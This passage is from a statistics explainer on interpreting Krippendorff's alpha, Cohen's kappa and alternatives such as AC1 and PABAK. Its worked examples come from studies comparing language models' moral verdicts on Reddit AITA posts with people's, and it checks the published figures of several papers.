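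Like pi, alpha pools the verdicts of all raters, so two raters whose verdicts are unrelated score zero only if they give each verdict at the same rate. If their rates differ, their verdicts match less often than two random draws from the pool, and alpha is negative. The shortfall in the match rate is a quarter of the sum of the squared gaps between the two raters' rates for each verdict.

A negative alpha could mean that one rater tends to blame the people whom the other clears, or that their verdicts are unrelated but they favor different ones. Kappa doesn't have this ambiguity, since it is zero for unrelated verdicts however often each rater gives each verdict.

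### The negative alphas for Llama 2 and Mistral

Of the seven models that Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested, GPT-4 had the highest alpha with Redditors, at 0.34. Claude Haiku had 0.17, Llama 2 7B −0.29 and Mistral 7B −0.52. Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe values below zero as systematic disagreement. Krippendorff also gives this explanation, along with sampling error, but sampling error can't explain −0.52 with more than 10,000 posts.

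Another explanation is the difference in verdict rates. People gave NTA to 76.4% of the posts and YTA to 17.0%, with 2.1% each for NAH and ESH and 2.4% for INFO. Mistral mostly chose NAH (39.4%) and ESH (35.5%), followed by INFO (11.3%), NTA (7.6%) and YTA (6.2%). Sachdeva and van Nuenen suggest that Mistral took the word "asshole" literally and questioned whether it suited either party, whereas the forum uses it as shorthand for being at fault. They also attribute the negative alphas of Mistral and Llama 2 to the models' unusual verdict rates, but they do not calculate how negative those rates alone would make alpha.

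The paper's appendix gives the rates to a tenth of a percentage point, which is precise enough to do so. The main text misprints two of GPT-4's rates, so anyone repeating the exercise should use the appendix. None of the baselines below appear in the paper.

Take nominal distance first. If Mistral's verdicts were unrelated to people's, the two would match on 8.7% of posts and differ on 91.3%. Two verdicts drawn from the pool would differ 72.7% of the time. Alpha would be:

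1 − 0.913/0.727 = −0.26

The reported value is twice as far below zero. It is in fact lower than any nominal alpha could be with these rates. If Mistral and people had not matched on a single post, observed disagreement would have been 1, and alpha would have been:

1 − 1/0.727 = −0.375

For an alpha of −0.52, they would have had to disagree on about 110% of the posts, which is impossible. The same problem affects six of Mistral's seven reported alphas, including the ones with GPT-4, Claude Haiku and Gemma. Unless the published rates or alphas are wrong, these values weren't calculated with nominal distance.

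Interval distance fits much better. Suppose the verdicts have the codes 0 to 4 in the order in which the paper's chart shows them: NTA, YTA, NAH, ESH, INFO. People's average code is then 0.37 and Mistral's is 2.37. If their verdicts were unrelated, the average squared difference between them on the same post would be 5.712, compared with 3.720 for two verdicts from the pool:

1 − 5.712/3.720 = −0.54

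The table repeats the calculation for the other models.

| Model compared with Redditors | Reported alpha | Unrelated verdicts, nominal | Unrelated verdicts, interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.29 | −0.40 | −0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.52 | −0.26 | −0.54 |

For Llama 2 and Mistral, the reported alphas are within 0.02 of what unrelated verdicts would give with interval distance. With ordinal distance, unrelated verdicts would give about −0.55 for Mistral but −0.49 for Llama 2, which fits the reported alphas much less well. If the distance was ordinal, Llama 2's verdicts must have followed people's fairly well, which seems unlikely for a model that gave YTA to 79% of the posts.

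The alphas between models provide a further check and suggest a slightly different numbering. For Mistral and Gemma, which both used ESH often, the reported value is −0.49. Unrelated verdicts would give −0.30 with the chart's order, but −0.47 if ESH comes before NAH, an order the paper uses elsewhere to list the verdicts. With that order, the values for unrelated verdicts are within about 0.07 of all 13 reported alphas that involve Mistral or Llama 2. Such a close match would be unlikely if the paper had used some other distance.

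This is still an inference, because the paper doesn't state the distance in its text or appendices. For the definition of alpha, it cites Krippendorff's 2011 document, which covers all of these distances. Later work by the same researchers doesn't settle the question, because its main comparisons use other measures. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) reports raw agreement between pairs of models before they debate, such as 66.1% for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use raw agreement and Cohen's kappa to compare verdicts under different prompts.

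If the distance was interval, the negative alphas are what one would expect if Llama 2's and Mistral's verdicts had little or no connection to people's on individual posts, and are not evidence that either model reversed people's verdicts. That is still a poor result, whereas a model that reliably blamed the posters whom people clear would at least be responding to the same features of the posts. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* cites the range of alphas from −0.64 to 0.34 as stark disagreement between models. The −0.64 is for Claude Haiku and Mistral, but unrelated verdicts would also give that value with ESH placed before NAH.

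The positive alphas are easier to interpret, because unrelated verdicts would give GPT-4 and Claude Haiku values close to zero with either distance. Both models agreed with people more than their verdict rates alone would produce. How much more is less clear, because interval distance counts a post that people marked INFO and GPT-4 marked NTA as 16 times the disagreement of one that people marked YTA and GPT-4 marked NTA. People gave INFO to only 2.4% of the posts, but if GPT-4 judged those posts in its usual proportions, they would account for about a third of all the disagreement in its alpha of 0.34. The nominal alpha can't be calculated from the published rates, because it requires the number of matches.

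Sachdeva and van Nuenen also computed alpha between repeated runs of each model, treating the runs as raters. GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.85 over two runs. The other models, with three runs each, ranged from 0.37 for Llama 2 to 0.89 for Claude Haiku. A model's verdict rates barely change between runs, so an alpha of zero here means unrelated verdicts. The finding that models agree with themselves more than with each other therefore doesn't depend on how one interprets the negative values, although the exact figures still depend on the distance used.

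### Default distances in common software

Researchers can easily use interval distance by accident, because some programs for computing alpha assume interval data by default and others assume nominal data.

| Software | Language | Default distance |
|---|---|---|
| kripp.alpha, in the irr package | R | Nominal |
| krippendorffs.alpha, in the krippendorffsalpha package | R | Interval |
| krippendorff_alpha | Python | Interval |
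| alpha, in the Evalica package | Python | Nominal |

The first entry comes from Lemon's manual page, *calculate Krippendorff's alpha reliability coefficient*, and the second from the manual page for *krippendorffs.alpha*. The third comes from a function header quoted in LightTag's *Simpledorff*, a post introducing a rival Python package, and the fourth from Evalica's *Alpha*. Two researchers could run the same AITA verdicts through the two R packages with default settings and publish quite different alphas.

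By default, krippendorff_alpha also converts every verdict to a number. It can't convert a label such as "NTA", so a user has to number the verdicts first. The calculation then runs without any warning that the distance is unsuitable. An example for another Python package, *Fast Krippendorff* (Castro, 2017), supplies only the data and doesn't mention a distance, which makes the choice easy to overlook.

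When a user specifies ordinal data, the function *krippendorffs.alpha* applies the same squared difference that it uses for interval data, and its manual warns that this may be inappropriate. To use Krippendorff's own ordinal distance, the user has to supply it separately.

### Checking a negative alpha

A paper that reports alpha should state which distance it used and, if the distance is not nominal, the order or numbers assigned to the verdicts. For the five AITA verdicts, the distance should be nominal unless the researcher has a reason to treat some mismatches as worse than others.

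A negative alpha should be compared with the alpha that unrelated verdicts would give. The simplest way to find that value is to shuffle the model's verdicts among the posts it judged, recompute alpha with the same distance, and average the result over about a thousand shuffles. This works with any distance and leaves missing verdicts where they were. With several raters, each rater's verdicts should be shuffled separately.

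If the real alpha is close to the shuffled average, the negative value reflects different verdict rates and is little evidence about individual cases. If it is well below the range of shuffled values, the model tends to contradict people case by case, and "systematic disagreement" is a fair description. An alpha well above that range shows some agreement on individual cases, even if it is negative. For example, Llama 2's −0.29 would have shown such agreement if it had been computed with nominal distance, because unrelated verdicts would have given −0.40.

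Readers of a published paper usually can't shuffle the verdicts, but they can do the same check for two raters if the paper gives each rater's verdict rates. For nominal distance, the result is 1 − (1 − K)/(1 − P), where K is kappa's chance agreement and P is pi's, each summed over all the verdicts. If the raters never matched, alpha would be 1 − 1/(1 − P), so a reported alpha below that can't have used nominal distance.

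## What happens to kappa when most cases share one verdict

Two raters can give the same verdict on nearly every case and still have a kappa close to zero. The low kappa can reflect a real disagreement, in which the raters hardly ever use the rare verdict on the same cases. Researchers often call the result the "kappa paradox" and set the low value aside, which is sometimes right. High raw agreement isn't enough to justify this, because raw agreement can also be high when the disagreement is real.

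### The two paradoxes

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. The prevalence paradox is that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when both raters strongly favor the same verdict. The bias paradox is that, for the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters' verdict rates differ than when they are similar.

Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, illustrates both paradoxes with tables of 100 cases. The version below labels Gwet's two categories NTA and YTA.

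| Pair of raters | Both NTA | Only A says NTA | Only B says NTA | Both YTA | NTA rates of A and B | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% and 50% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% and 80% | 80% | 0.375 |
| 3 | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% and 70% | 60% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% and 30% | 60% | 0.26 |

Pairs 1 and 2 show the prevalence paradox. Each pair disagrees on 20 cases, but kappa compares that count with the number of disagreements expected if the two raters' verdicts were unrelated. For pair 1 the expected number is 50, and 20 is 60% lower, so kappa is 0.6. The raters in pair 2 give NTA so often that the expected number is only 32, and 20 is 37.5% lower, so kappa is 0.375.

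Pairs 3 and 4 show the bias paradox. Both have 40 mismatches, but the raters in pair 3 have much more similar verdict rates. Gwet argues that most researchers would want a coefficient to be higher for pair 3. Kappa is higher for pair 4, because raters with such different rates would disagree on 54 cases if their verdicts were unrelated, compared with 46 for pair 3. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that in general, at a fixed level of raw agreement, kappa is lower for judges with similar verdict rates than for judges with different ones.

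Dividing kappa by its maximum makes the contrast worse. Given the verdict rates, the highest possible kappa is 0.44 for pair 4 and 0.78 for pair 3, so the ratios are 0.58 and 0.17.

Some statisticians don't regard the bias paradox as a fault. Hertzberg, Xu and Haber (2006), in *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen’s Kappa*, point out that raters with different habits are less likely to agree by chance. If they agree as often as two similar raters do, less of their agreement is probably due to chance, and an index of agreement should be higher. This argument is good for testing whether both raters respond to the same features of a case, but weaker for testing whether a model judges as people do. A model that blames half as many posters as people do has departed from their judgment, and that difference should not raise its score.

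### Separating prevalence from bias

Along with PABAK, Byrt, Bishop and Carlin published a formula that shows how much each paradox contributes to a given kappa. Xie, in *Agree or Disagree?*, sets it out using two indexes:

- The prevalence index (PI) is the number of cases on which both raters give one verdict, minus the number on which both give the other, divided by the total.
- The bias index (BI) is the difference between the two kinds of mismatch, divided by the total. It equals the gap between the raters' verdict rates.

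kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

For pair 3, PABAK is 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20, PI is (45 − 15)/100 = 0.30, and BI is (15 − 25)/100 = −0.10:

kappa = (0.20 − 0.09 + 0.01) / (1 − 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.12/0.92 = 0.130

This matches the value from Cohen's formula. The indexes enter the calculation only as squares, so kappa is the same whichever verdict dominates and whichever rater is more lenient. Unless agreement is perfect, a larger prevalence index lowers kappa and a larger bias index raises it. The prevalence index depends on both raters' verdicts, so it is not the same as prevalence in the human reference. A model that almost always answered NTA could produce a large prevalence index even on a sample where people's verdicts were evenly split.

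The formula also shows that pairs 3 and 4 don't isolate the effect of bias, because prevalence changes too. Pair 4 has a PI of −0.10 and a BI of 0.30, so the two indexes have swapped sizes from pair 3. If only the bias index had risen to 0.30, kappa would have gone from 0.13 to 0.20. The rest of the rise, to 0.26, comes from the smaller prevalence index. The prevalence paradox therefore accounts for about half of the rise in this famous example of the bias paradox.

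Bias and prevalence also differ in how much they can change kappa. The bias index can't exceed the share of mismatches, so it stays small when raw agreement is high. At 90% raw agreement, a gap between the raters' rates can add at most 0.05 to kappa. The prevalence index can be as large as raw agreement, and at 90% it can lower kappa from 0.80 to −0.05. When a model matches people on most cases, prevalence is usually the bigger concern.

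Prevalence and bias both have small effects on kappa in Li and colleagues' table of 813 posts. The prevalence index has an absolute value of 0.08, and the bias index has an absolute value of 0.14. Combined with a PABAK of 0.525, these give the kappa of 0.532 found earlier.

### Kappa for a model with fixed hit rates

In Gwet's first two pairs, raw agreement stays at 80% while the verdict rates change. In real comparisons, a new mix of cases usually changes raw agreement as well, so holding the model's hit rates fixed is more realistic. These rates are *h*, how often the model blames a poster whom people blame, and *s*, how often it clears a poster whom people clear.

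Let *p* be the share of posters whom people blame. The model's raw agreement and its rate of blame, *q*, are then:

raw agreement = ph + (1 − p)s

q = ph + (1 − p)(1 − s)

If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, the share of mismatches would be p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The actual share is lower by 2p(1 − p)(h + s − 1). Kappa is the second quantity divided by the first:

kappa = 2p(1 − p)(h + s − 1) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

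When people's verdicts are evenly split, this reduces to h + s − 1, whatever the model's own rate of blame.

In Li and colleagues' study, the models' majority vote matched people's verdicts on 64.0% of YTA posts and 90.1% of NTA posts. On the forum's natural mix, where people blame about 18% of posters, the majority vote would blame 19.7%. If its verdicts were unrelated to people's, the two would disagree on 30.6% of posts. At the study's hit rates they would disagree on 14.6%, which is 16.0 percentage points fewer. Kappa is that reduction divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so it would be 0.160/0.306, or 0.52. The table repeats the calculation for other mixes.

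| Posters blamed by people | Raw agreement | Constant judge (always NTA) | Kappa | Models' YTA verdicts that people share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 87% |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 73% |
| 18% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 59% |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 42% |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 25% |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 12% |

At these hit rates, moderate skew barely changes kappa. Between an even split and the forum's natural mix, kappa changes by only 0.02, while raw agreement rises by eight percentage points. Extreme skew does lower kappa, which has fallen by more than two thirds by the last row, even though raw agreement is at its highest there.

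Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) conclude in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* that the paradox becomes evident much earlier, once one category covers more than 60% of cases. That threshold seems too cautious. With Li and colleagues' hit rates, kappa is slightly higher at a 70:30 split than at 50:50. In Gwet's calculations for two raters who each classify 90% of cases correctly, kappa falls only from 0.64 at 50:50 to 0.60 at 70:30. It falls steeply at more uneven splits, to 0.39 when the rare category covers 10% of cases and 0.07 when it covers 1%.

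How much kappa drops depends on which kind of error a model makes. When people blame few posters, nearly all the mismatches are posters whom people cleared and the model blamed. If the models in the last row of the table blamed 1% of the posters people cleared instead of 10%, kappa would be 0.59 instead of 0.17. If they only improved on the posters people blamed, blaming 90% of them instead of 64%, kappa would rise only to 0.24.

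As blame becomes rarer, kappa therefore falls more for harsh models than for lenient ones. The hit rates in Cheng and colleagues' evenly split sample illustrate this.

| Model and way of asking | Hit rates (YTA, NTA) | Kappa if people blame 50% | 18% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one-word verdict | 48%, 95% | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o, free reply | 64%, 79% | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one-word verdict | 82%, 53% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

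The two ways of asking GPT-4o give the same kappa on a balanced sample, but their kappas would differ by 0.14 on the forum's natural mix of verdicts. Gemini's kappa would fall by nearly half on that mix. A researcher can't assume that moderate skew is harmless without checking the hit rates.

The direction of the skew also matters. If people blamed 82% of posters instead of 18%, the majority vote in Li and colleagues' study would have a kappa of 0.34 and a raw agreement of only 0.69. Blame would then be the most common verdict, and it is the verdict these lenient models miss most often.

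### When hit rates stay fixed

These calculations assume that the hit rates do not change with the mix. That assumption is safe, apart from sampling error, when a researcher removes some of the blamed posters from a sample at random, because those who remain are just as easy or hard to judge as before. A model that judges each post in a separate prompt also gets no information about how rare blame has become. A person who reads hundreds of posts in a row might notice that blame is rare and start to judge differently.

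The assumption is much less safe when the new mix comes from a different source of cases. Li and colleagues' hit rates, for example, come from a sample without contested posts. In a community that blames only 2% of posters, those few may have done something so bad that any model would blame them, or their cases may have been borderline, with a handful of votes deciding the verdict. The table shows the effect of changing the mix alone, but a real change of sample would usually change the hit rates too.

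### Is the fall in kappa a fault?

Statisticians have argued about this for decades. Xie regards kappa as too unstable to interpret but also reports the views of its defenders. Werner Vach argued in 2005 that kappa should depend on the raters' observed verdict rates, since its purpose is to correct for them. He also argued that the true mix of cases has a negligible effect on kappa. For the majority vote in Li and colleagues' study, this is true when people blame between about a fifth and a half of posters, but not when they blame 5%.

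Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda offered a different defense in 2004. In their view, a kappa of zero means either that the raters can't detect the differences among the cases or that the cases hardly differ. Xie finds this unconvincing, because two qualified raters who agree on 80% or 90% of cases should get some credit.

The last column of the prevalence table supports Kraemer and colleagues. When people blame half the posters, they agree with 87% of the models' YTA verdicts. When people blame 2%, they agree with only 12%, because the models blame about 110 posters in every thousand and people blame only 13 of those. Anyone who used the models to find blameworthy conduct in such a sample would mostly find conduct that people excuse. The models are no worse at judging any particular post, but their verdicts are a poorer guide to people's verdicts, and the low kappa reflects that.

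Kappa thus depends on the sample of cases as well as the model, and it is misleading when researchers treat it as a property of the model alone. The textbook page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* reproduces the popular scale of Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0 to 0.20 "slight". The same models, with the same hit rates, would show "moderate" agreement if 18% of posters were blamed, "fair" at 5% and "slight" at 2%.

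### One hundred edited dilemmas

Human ratings published by van Nuenen and Sachdeva show how hard it can be to interpret a low kappa from real data. To test whether rewording a dilemma changes a model's verdict, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit AITA posts, for instance by adding an irrelevant detail or retelling the story in the third person. Two reviewers then checked the quality of the text in 100 of the edited dilemmas. The reviewers weren't giving moral verdicts, but the statistics work the same way.

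The paper's appendix gives each reviewer's rate of "yes" answers and the reviewers' raw agreement, which is enough to work out all four cells for each check. In the table below, "flagged" means a reviewer found a problem.

| Check | Raw agreement | Kappa | Flagged by reviewer 1 | Flagged by reviewer 2 | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core conflict preserved | 100% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
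| Intended feature changed | 98% | 0.00 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Text coherent | 96% | 0.32 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Overall pass | 94% | −0.02 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| No unintended changes | 75% | −0.04 | 19 | 8 | 1 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the whole pattern to the kappa paradox, in which extreme verdict rates make kappa low or undefined even when raw agreement is high. This explanation is reasonable for most of the rows.

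Reviewer 1 never flagged an edit for failing to change the intended feature, so kappa is zero, as it always is when one reviewer gives the same verdict every time. The 98% agreement still shows that both reviewers accepted almost all of the edits. It doesn't show whether they would flag the same bad edits, because reviewer 1 flagged none.

On both coherence and overall pass, reviewer 1 flagged one of the 100 dilemmas and reviewer 2 flagged five. With those rates, kappa can take only two values. It is 0.32 ("fair" agreement) if reviewer 2 also flagged reviewer 1's dilemma, as happened on coherence, and −0.02 (no agreement beyond chance) otherwise, as happened on overall pass. One jointly flagged dilemma therefore accounts for the whole difference between the two kappas.

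Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that when the categories are very uneven, small changes in the data change kappa a great deal, and its standard error is typically large. The values 0.32 and −0.02 should be treated as almost no evidence for or against agreement.

Averages over such rows are no more informative. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report a mean kappa of 0.07 and a mean Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24. The gap comes from the first row, which has no kappa but an alpha of 1.00. Without that row, the mean alpha is 0.05, so the gap is not evidence that alpha is less affected by skew.

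Another check in the same paper had balanced verdicts. Two raters read 100 reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that some models produce before answering, and noted whether the model had gone back to check its conclusion. They agreed on 94.9% of the traces, almost the same as the 94% for overall pass, but kappa was 0.90. A kappa of 0.90 at that level of agreement implies a chance agreement of about one half, so the raters must have found such checking in roughly half of the traces.

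### The row that is not a paradox

The paradox does not explain the result for unintended changes, where the reviewers had plenty of chances to agree on a problem. One flagged 19 dilemmas and the other flagged eight, so they could have agreed on as many as eight, but they agreed on only one. If their flags had been unrelated, they would have agreed on 1.5 on average, and on one or none about half the time. These counts are no evidence that the two reviewers were looking for the same thing.

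The verdict rates did not force kappa down to zero either. If all eight of reviewer 2's flags had fallen on dilemmas that reviewer 1 also flagged, raw agreement would have been 89% and kappa 0.54. The actual raw agreement was 75%, slightly below the 76% expected by chance. A constant judge who never flagged anything would agree with reviewer 2 much more often, on 92% of the dilemmas.

An evenly split sample would not raise kappa above zero either. Reviewer 1 flagged one of the eight dilemmas that reviewer 2 flagged (12.5%) and passed 74 of the other 92 (80.4%). If those rates held in a sample where reviewer 2 flagged half the dilemmas, kappa would be 0.125 + 0.804 − 1, or −0.07. With reviewer 1 as the reference instead, it would be −0.03. By contrast, kappa for the majority vote in Li and colleagues' study would rise from 0.17 when people blame 2% of posters to 0.54 when they blame half.

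The disagreement matters somewhat to the study because an unintended change could alter a model's verdict for reasons other than the one under test, and the two reviewers flagged 26 dilemmas between them. Both nonetheless passed 94 of the 100 overall, so they must have regarded most of the changes as minor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the disagreements as limited to small artifacts such as shifts of tone or awkwardly placed sentences. That may well be true, but the reviewers still disagreed about which dilemmas to flag.

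### How other studies read a low kappa

The label "kappa paradox" is common in recent work with language models. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting the reasoning from court judgments, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for ratings of the form of summaries, despite exact agreement of 78.6%, and calls this a textbook instance of the paradox. All the ratings were within one point of each other, and two different weightings gave the same kappa, so the raters probably used just two neighboring scores. If so, the lowest possible kappa at that level of agreement is −0.12, and a value of −0.11 means that the raters practically never both gave the rarer score to the same summary. The sample may have been too small for them to do so, since 11 matches out of 14 would give 78.6%. The number of summaries that received the rarer score would show whether the lack of overlap was due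 to chance or disagreement.

Zec and colleagues' own example has a similar problem. Three evaluators recorded whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomized individuals or whole communities. Raw agreement was 0.842, but kappa was only 0.042. Zec and colleagues attribute the gap to the paradox and recommend replacing kappa with Gwet's AC1, which is 0.88 here.

In the published counts, one evaluator never chose "community", and the other two chose it four and six times. The raw agreement of 0.842 is 48 out of 57, which must be the share of trials on which all three chose "individual", because averaging the agreement of each pair of evaluators would give at least 0.88 with these counts. The two evaluators who chose "community" therefore did so on nine trials in total and agreed on one. The high raw agreement shows that community trials were rare, but it is poor evidence that the evaluators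 could recognize one.

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) takes the opposite view of similar data. Three language models annotated a set of answers, and for one label nearly every annotation was "false". Raw agreement was high and kappa was low, which the paper interprets as real disagreement about which answers deserved the label. This is the better starting point, since kappa is low because the models' few positive annotations seldom coincide. But this interpretation also requires checking how many positive annotations there were, because three models that each flagged two answers could have picked different ones by chance.

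*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to kappa and alpha, partly to distinguish inconsistent judging from the effects of extreme imbalance. Raw agreement is worth reporting, but it isn't enough to tell the two apart. In Gwet's pair 2, raw agreement is 80%, and the raters share 10 of the 30 cases that either of them placed in the rare category. Two other raters could also agree on 80% of cases if each placed 10 cases in the rare category and none were the same. Kappa would be 0.375 for Gwet's pair and −0.11 for the other pair.

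### Steps for interpreting a low kappa

A reader can usually carry out these steps if a paper gives the number of cases, the raw agreement and both raters' verdict rates.

1. **Find out how often the raters shared the rare verdict.** Add the number of times each rater used it, subtract the number of mismatches, and halve the result. For unintended changes, this is (19 + 8 − 25)/2 = 1.

2. **Compare that number with its possible range.** The most the raters could have shared is the smaller of their two counts, here eight. The number expected from unrelated verdicts is the product of the counts divided by the number of cases, here 1.5. If the most they could have shared is only one or two, the data can't distinguish a prevalence effect from disagreement, and the remedy is to collect more cases of the rare verdict.

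3. **Work out kappa for an even mix.** Take one rater as the reference (for a model, the human one), add the two hit rates and subtract one. If the result is much higher than the reported kappa, skew explains much of the low value. If it is also near zero, the raters disagree about which cases deserve the rare verdict. The result is unreliable when it rests on a handful of cases. For the coherence check, it is 0.20 with reviewer 2 as the reference and 0.96 with reviewer 1.

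4. **Look at which way the mismatches go.** If nearly all of them are cases that one rater flagged and the other passed, the raters may share a standard but apply it more or less strictly. If both raters flagged many cases that the other passed, as with the 18 and seven unintended changes, they are probably applying different standards.

5. **Decide whether the sample has the right mix for the question.** A low kappa caused by skew still matters if the model will face the same skew in use, because most of its rare verdicts may be ones that people reject. It matters less if the researcher wants to compare the model with one tested on a different mix. In that case, the hit rates are a better basis for comparison than the two kappas.

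## Choosing what to report beside kappa, or instead of it

A low kappa on skewed verdicts is awkward to publish and hard to interpret, so researchers often look for another number. Some replace kappa with AC1 or PABAK, which stay high when raw agreement is high. Others keep kappa or alpha and accept the low value, because a few rare verdicts are poor evidence that raters can tell cases apart. Still others report agreement separately for each verdict instead of using a single number.

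### The case for AC1 and PABAK

Two raters who call most cases positive may both have correctly recognized that most are positive. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that kappa gives no credit for this expertise. The paper also objects that kappa's chance term describes raters who always guess, which real raters don't do. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* similarly objects that the popular coefficients assume raters guess on purpose and as much as possible, whereas typical raters guess reluctantly.

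Researchers often cite a psychiatric study for AC1, *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013). Nine raters in Thailand worked in pairs and recorded which of twelve personality disorders each of 67 patients had. Four pairs saw enough patients for analysis (19, 16, 10 and 8), which produced 48 two-by-two tables. Kappa averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0 to 1.00, while AC1 averaged 0.95 and ranged from 0.75 to 1.00. The researchers, who included Gwet, concluded that AC1 is superior because it is more stable and stays close to the percentage of agreement.

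The tables that make kappa look worst contain very little information. In four tables, one rater diagnosed a single patient and the other diagnosed nobody, and kappa was 0 while AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89. In ten more tables, neither rater diagnosed anyone. Kappa is then zero divided by zero, although the paper lists it as 1.000. None of these 14 tables can show whether two raters would recognize the same disorder. The study also had no independent measure of how reliable the raters were, so it can't show that 0.89 is closer to the truth than 0. It does show that AC1 tracks raw agreement, but a report can give raw agreement directly.

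Work on language models has nonetheless adopted AC1 widely. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) cites Wongpakaran and colleagues when it chooses AC1 over kappa for models that select studies for literature reviews. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) uses AC1 for yes-or-no ratings by people and models to avoid kappa's paradoxes. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together. Kappa falls to 0.000 where one annotator used only the dominant label, and the paper relies on raw agreement and AC1 to conclude that the annotators were consistently reliable.

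### The case for keeping kappa or alpha

In a 2013 reply to *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices* (Zhao, Liu and Deng, 2012), Klaus Krippendorff defended low values of kappa, pi and alpha. In the hypothetical case at the center of the dispute, two doctors test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each finds one person with the disease, but not the same person. They agree on 998 people, yet all three coefficients are slightly below zero. AC1 would be 0.998 and PABAK 0.996.

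Zhao and colleagues considered the low values a paradox, but Krippendorff thought they were correct because the doctors never agreed that anybody was ill. He wrote that "nobody in her right mind should trust a doctor" who treated patients on such results. Werner Vach's 2005 argument that kappa has to respond to the verdict rates it corrects for, made in kappa's defense, leads to the same conclusion.

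Gwet (2013), in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, quotes the reply and rejects it for two reasons. First, Gwet argues that an agreement coefficient should measure how far raters agree, whereas measuring how well a test detects a rare disease requires a different study and a different statistic, the odds ratio. Second, the coefficients also stay near zero when the disease is common. Each doctor then finds one healthy person in 1,000, again not the same person, and they agree that the other 998 are ill.

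The second objection fails because swapping the labels leaves the numbers in the table the same. After the swap, the doctors have shown no ability to recognize a healthy person, and a constant judge who called everyone ill would match each of them on 999 people. The first objection is stronger, but the odds ratio doesn't support Gwet. It is the product of the two matching cells divided by the product of the two mismatching ones, or 0 × 998 / (1 × 1) = 0, its lowest possible value. Krippendorff also went too far in calling the test "totally unreliable", since that verdict depends on only two patients. The 1,000 tests produced almost no evidence about detecting the disease, but the figure of 0.998 doesn't show this.

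*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* contains a real pair of results like this. Language models judged whether advice refused the user's request, and the researchers checked whether each model gave the same answer to the text in six languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched itself 99.88% of the time and Command-A 99.89%. PABAK would be 0.998 for both, but alpha was 0.86 for Gemini and 0.00 for Command-A.

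The published figures suggest why. With 300 pieces of advice in six languages, a single stray "refusal" among 1,800 labels would produce 99.89%. Gemini's figures fit about seven "refusal" labels, six of them probably on one text in all six languages. Alpha therefore reflected a real difference, since Gemini recognized a refusal consistently and Command-A had no comparable case, but the difference of 0.86 depended on roughly one text.

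Some researchers choose kappa because their data are skewed. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes kappa as robust to class imbalance and reports values of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 for three models against a human consensus. The papers that switched to AC1 say the opposite. Kappa is robust in that a judge cannot score well by repeating the common verdict, but its value can still change when the mix of cases changes.

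### Testing the coefficients with a constant judge

One way to decide between these positions is to score a judge known to be useless. Suppose people blame 18% of posters, as on AITA, and a constant judge clears everyone. The table compares this judge with the majority vote of Li and colleagues' five models, at the hit rates used earlier, and with a shuffled version of that vote.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Pi | PABAK | AC1 |
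|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' majority vote | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.789 |
| Constant judge (always NTA) | 0.82 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.64 | 0.785 |
| Shuffled judge | 0.69 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.559 |

Kappa and pi clearly separate the majority vote from the constant judge. PABAK separates them by 0.07, just twice the difference in raw agreement. AC1 gives them almost the same score.

The reason lies in AC1's chance term, which depends on the pooled rate of blame. For the majority vote and people together, that rate is 18.8%, and the chance term is 2 × 0.188 × 0.812 = 0.306. The constant judge blames nobody, so its pooled rate is only 9% and its chance term is 2 × 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.164. AC1 falls short of 1 by the share of mismatches divided by one minus the chance term:

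majority vote: 0.146 / 0.694 = 0.211

constant judge: 0.180 / 0.836 = 0.215

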